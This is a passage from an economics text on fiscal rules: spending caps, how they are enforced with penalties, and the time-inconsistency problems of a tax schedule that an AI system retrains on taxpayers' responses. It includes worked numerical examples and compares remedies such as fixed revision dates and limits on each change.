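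In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a person who tends to spend too much now but learns about their own needs in ways nobody else can check. They apply the same reasoning to governments and find that a simple spending cap is the best rule under certain conditions, mainly that the likelihood of a given level of need does not fall too sharply as need rises.

A simplified version shows how a cap works. Suppose a government's true need is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 130, and it always wants to spend 10 more than it needs. The harm to society is the square of the difference between need and spending.

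| Rule | What the government spends | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 110 | 133 |
| No limit | Need plus 10 | 100 |
| Cap of 120 | Need plus 10, up to 120 | 67 |

The cap applies when need is above 110. Need averages 120 in those cases, so the cap is right on average. If the government instead wanted to spend 20 too much, the best cap would be 110, which would always apply and leave no flexibility. A rule should therefore allow less freedom when the government's bias is large compared with the variation in its needs.

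In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original paper's results. They showed that the best rule may require a government in the greatest need to accept a burden that benefits nobody, such as a wasteful procedure, in exchange for permission to spend more.

A cap also needs enforcement. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study a society that can enforce a limit only with penalties that also hurt society and cannot exceed a maximum. Under a condition similar to the one in Amador and colleagues' paper but stricter, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any breach. Small penalties for small breaches would hurt society without deterring enough.

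In the example, suppose the largest possible penalty harms the government and society by 225 each. With a cap of 120, the government breaks the rule whenever need exceeds 125, because it then wants to spend more than 15 above the cap, and obeying would harm it by more than 15², or 225. If society raised the cap to 125, the government would always obey and the average harm would be 72. If society kept the cap at 120 and imposed the penalty in one case out of eight, the average harm would be 100.

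The tighter limit can be better when extreme needs are rarer. Halac and Yared show that a rule should allow occasional breaches only if the available penalties are weak and the needs that cause them are relatively unlikely. Some of the fiscal rule suspensions described earlier may therefore have been part of a sensible rule rather than a failure of it. The model also implies that a government should tighten its limits when it strengthens enforcement, for example with an independent fiscal council.

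### A tax rule retrained on taxpayers' responses

Nobody has tested a tax schedule that an AI system keeps retraining on real taxpayers' behaviour. Kydland and Prescott described a similar process in 1977, with economists in place of the AI system. Officials estimate how people behave and choose the best policy for that behaviour. People then adapt to the policy, so officials estimate again. In some of the models Kydland and Prescott tried, this process never settled and made the economy less stable. In most, it settled on a policy that looked best at every step but was worse than a good rule fixed in advance. They later noted that the best tax plan is inconsistent over time even when the future is certain.

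Retraining could go wrong when investment responds slowly to taxes. A company cannot easily move a factory it has already built, so a tax increase has little effect on its activity in the first year. Over ten years, it may stop replacing machines and build elsewhere. Suppose the elasticity of income is 0.2 after one year and 0.8 after ten. With the same invented values as before (0.4 for G and 2 for α), the Saez formula gives a tax rate of 60 percent using the one-year elasticity and 27 percent using the ten-year elasticity. A system that retrains every year on the latest responses would learn the one-year elasticity and set the rate far too high. Companies that expected this would build fewer factories from the start.

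Large taxpayers could also try to influence what the system learns. Suppose a few firms earn most of the income in the top bracket, and each earns 100 a year taxed at 60 percent. A firm that gives up 20 for one year loses 8 after tax. If the firms' combined reductions make income look so sensitive to tax that the system cuts the rate to 27 percent, each firm saves 33 in every later year. An ordinary taxpayer has no such incentive, because one person among millions barely affects the estimate.

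That changes if the system sets each person's rate using their own history. Someone who works extra hours one year would reveal that they can earn more and might face a higher rate afterwards, like the low-cost supplier who accepts 4. The simulated workers in the AI Economist shifted income between years to exploit a tax schedule, and real taxpayers could do the same to hide what they can earn.

### What each remedy gives up

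A government can revise a rule on fixed dates, so that people know how long they will benefit from extra effort, but they may hold back just before each revision. In the factory example, where the bonus is 10 per unit, suppose the planner resets the target every three years based on output in the third year. Extra units in the first two years don't reduce later bonuses. An extra unit in the third year earns 10 but raises the target by 0.6 in each of the next three years, which costs the workers 18 in later bonuses. Basing the target on average output over all three years would spread the disincentive evenly without reducing it, because each extra unit would still cost 6. Fixed dates also leave a faulty rule in force until the next revision, unless the government has a separate emergency procedure.

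Limits on the size of each change reduce the reward for holding back. If the agency in the earlier example could change a price by at most 5 a year, it could not go from 4 to 10. Low-cost suppliers would gain nothing by waiting, and the agency would again gain 480. But if all the suppliers' costs rose to 10, the agency could not buy anything in the second year. The tuna commission's limit has the same drawback, since it also restricts cuts when the stock is in trouble. A limit on each step does not help much if every revision goes in the same direction. At 5 percentage points a year, the tax rate would rise from 27 to 60 percent in seven years, well within the life of most factories.

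A government can also refuse to use a person's past behaviour when it sets that person's rate. In the supplier example, the agency would have to offer everyone the same price in the second year. It would choose 4, because that brings 240 and a price of 10 brings only 120. One supplier's refusal would not change this, so low-cost suppliers would accept at once. However, the rule would be less accurate. North Carolina, for example, used earlier scores so that teachers would not lose bonuses for teaching students who started far behind. Researchers could still use individual records to estimate how people respond to a tax, as long as no person's record affected their own rate. This remedy would not protect companies from a higher rate on all existing factories.

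For companies to invest without fearing the next revision, the government has to protect past choices, for example by letting each factory keep the tax rate that applied when the company built it. But any mistake in the original rate then lasts as long as the factory. If the rate is 27 percent and should have been 37, the government loses 100 a year on existing factories that earn 1,000. Two identical factories would also pay different rates because of their age, much as American pensioners born days apart received different pensions after 1977. Companies that hear a higher rate is coming also have a reason to build quickly to secure the old one.
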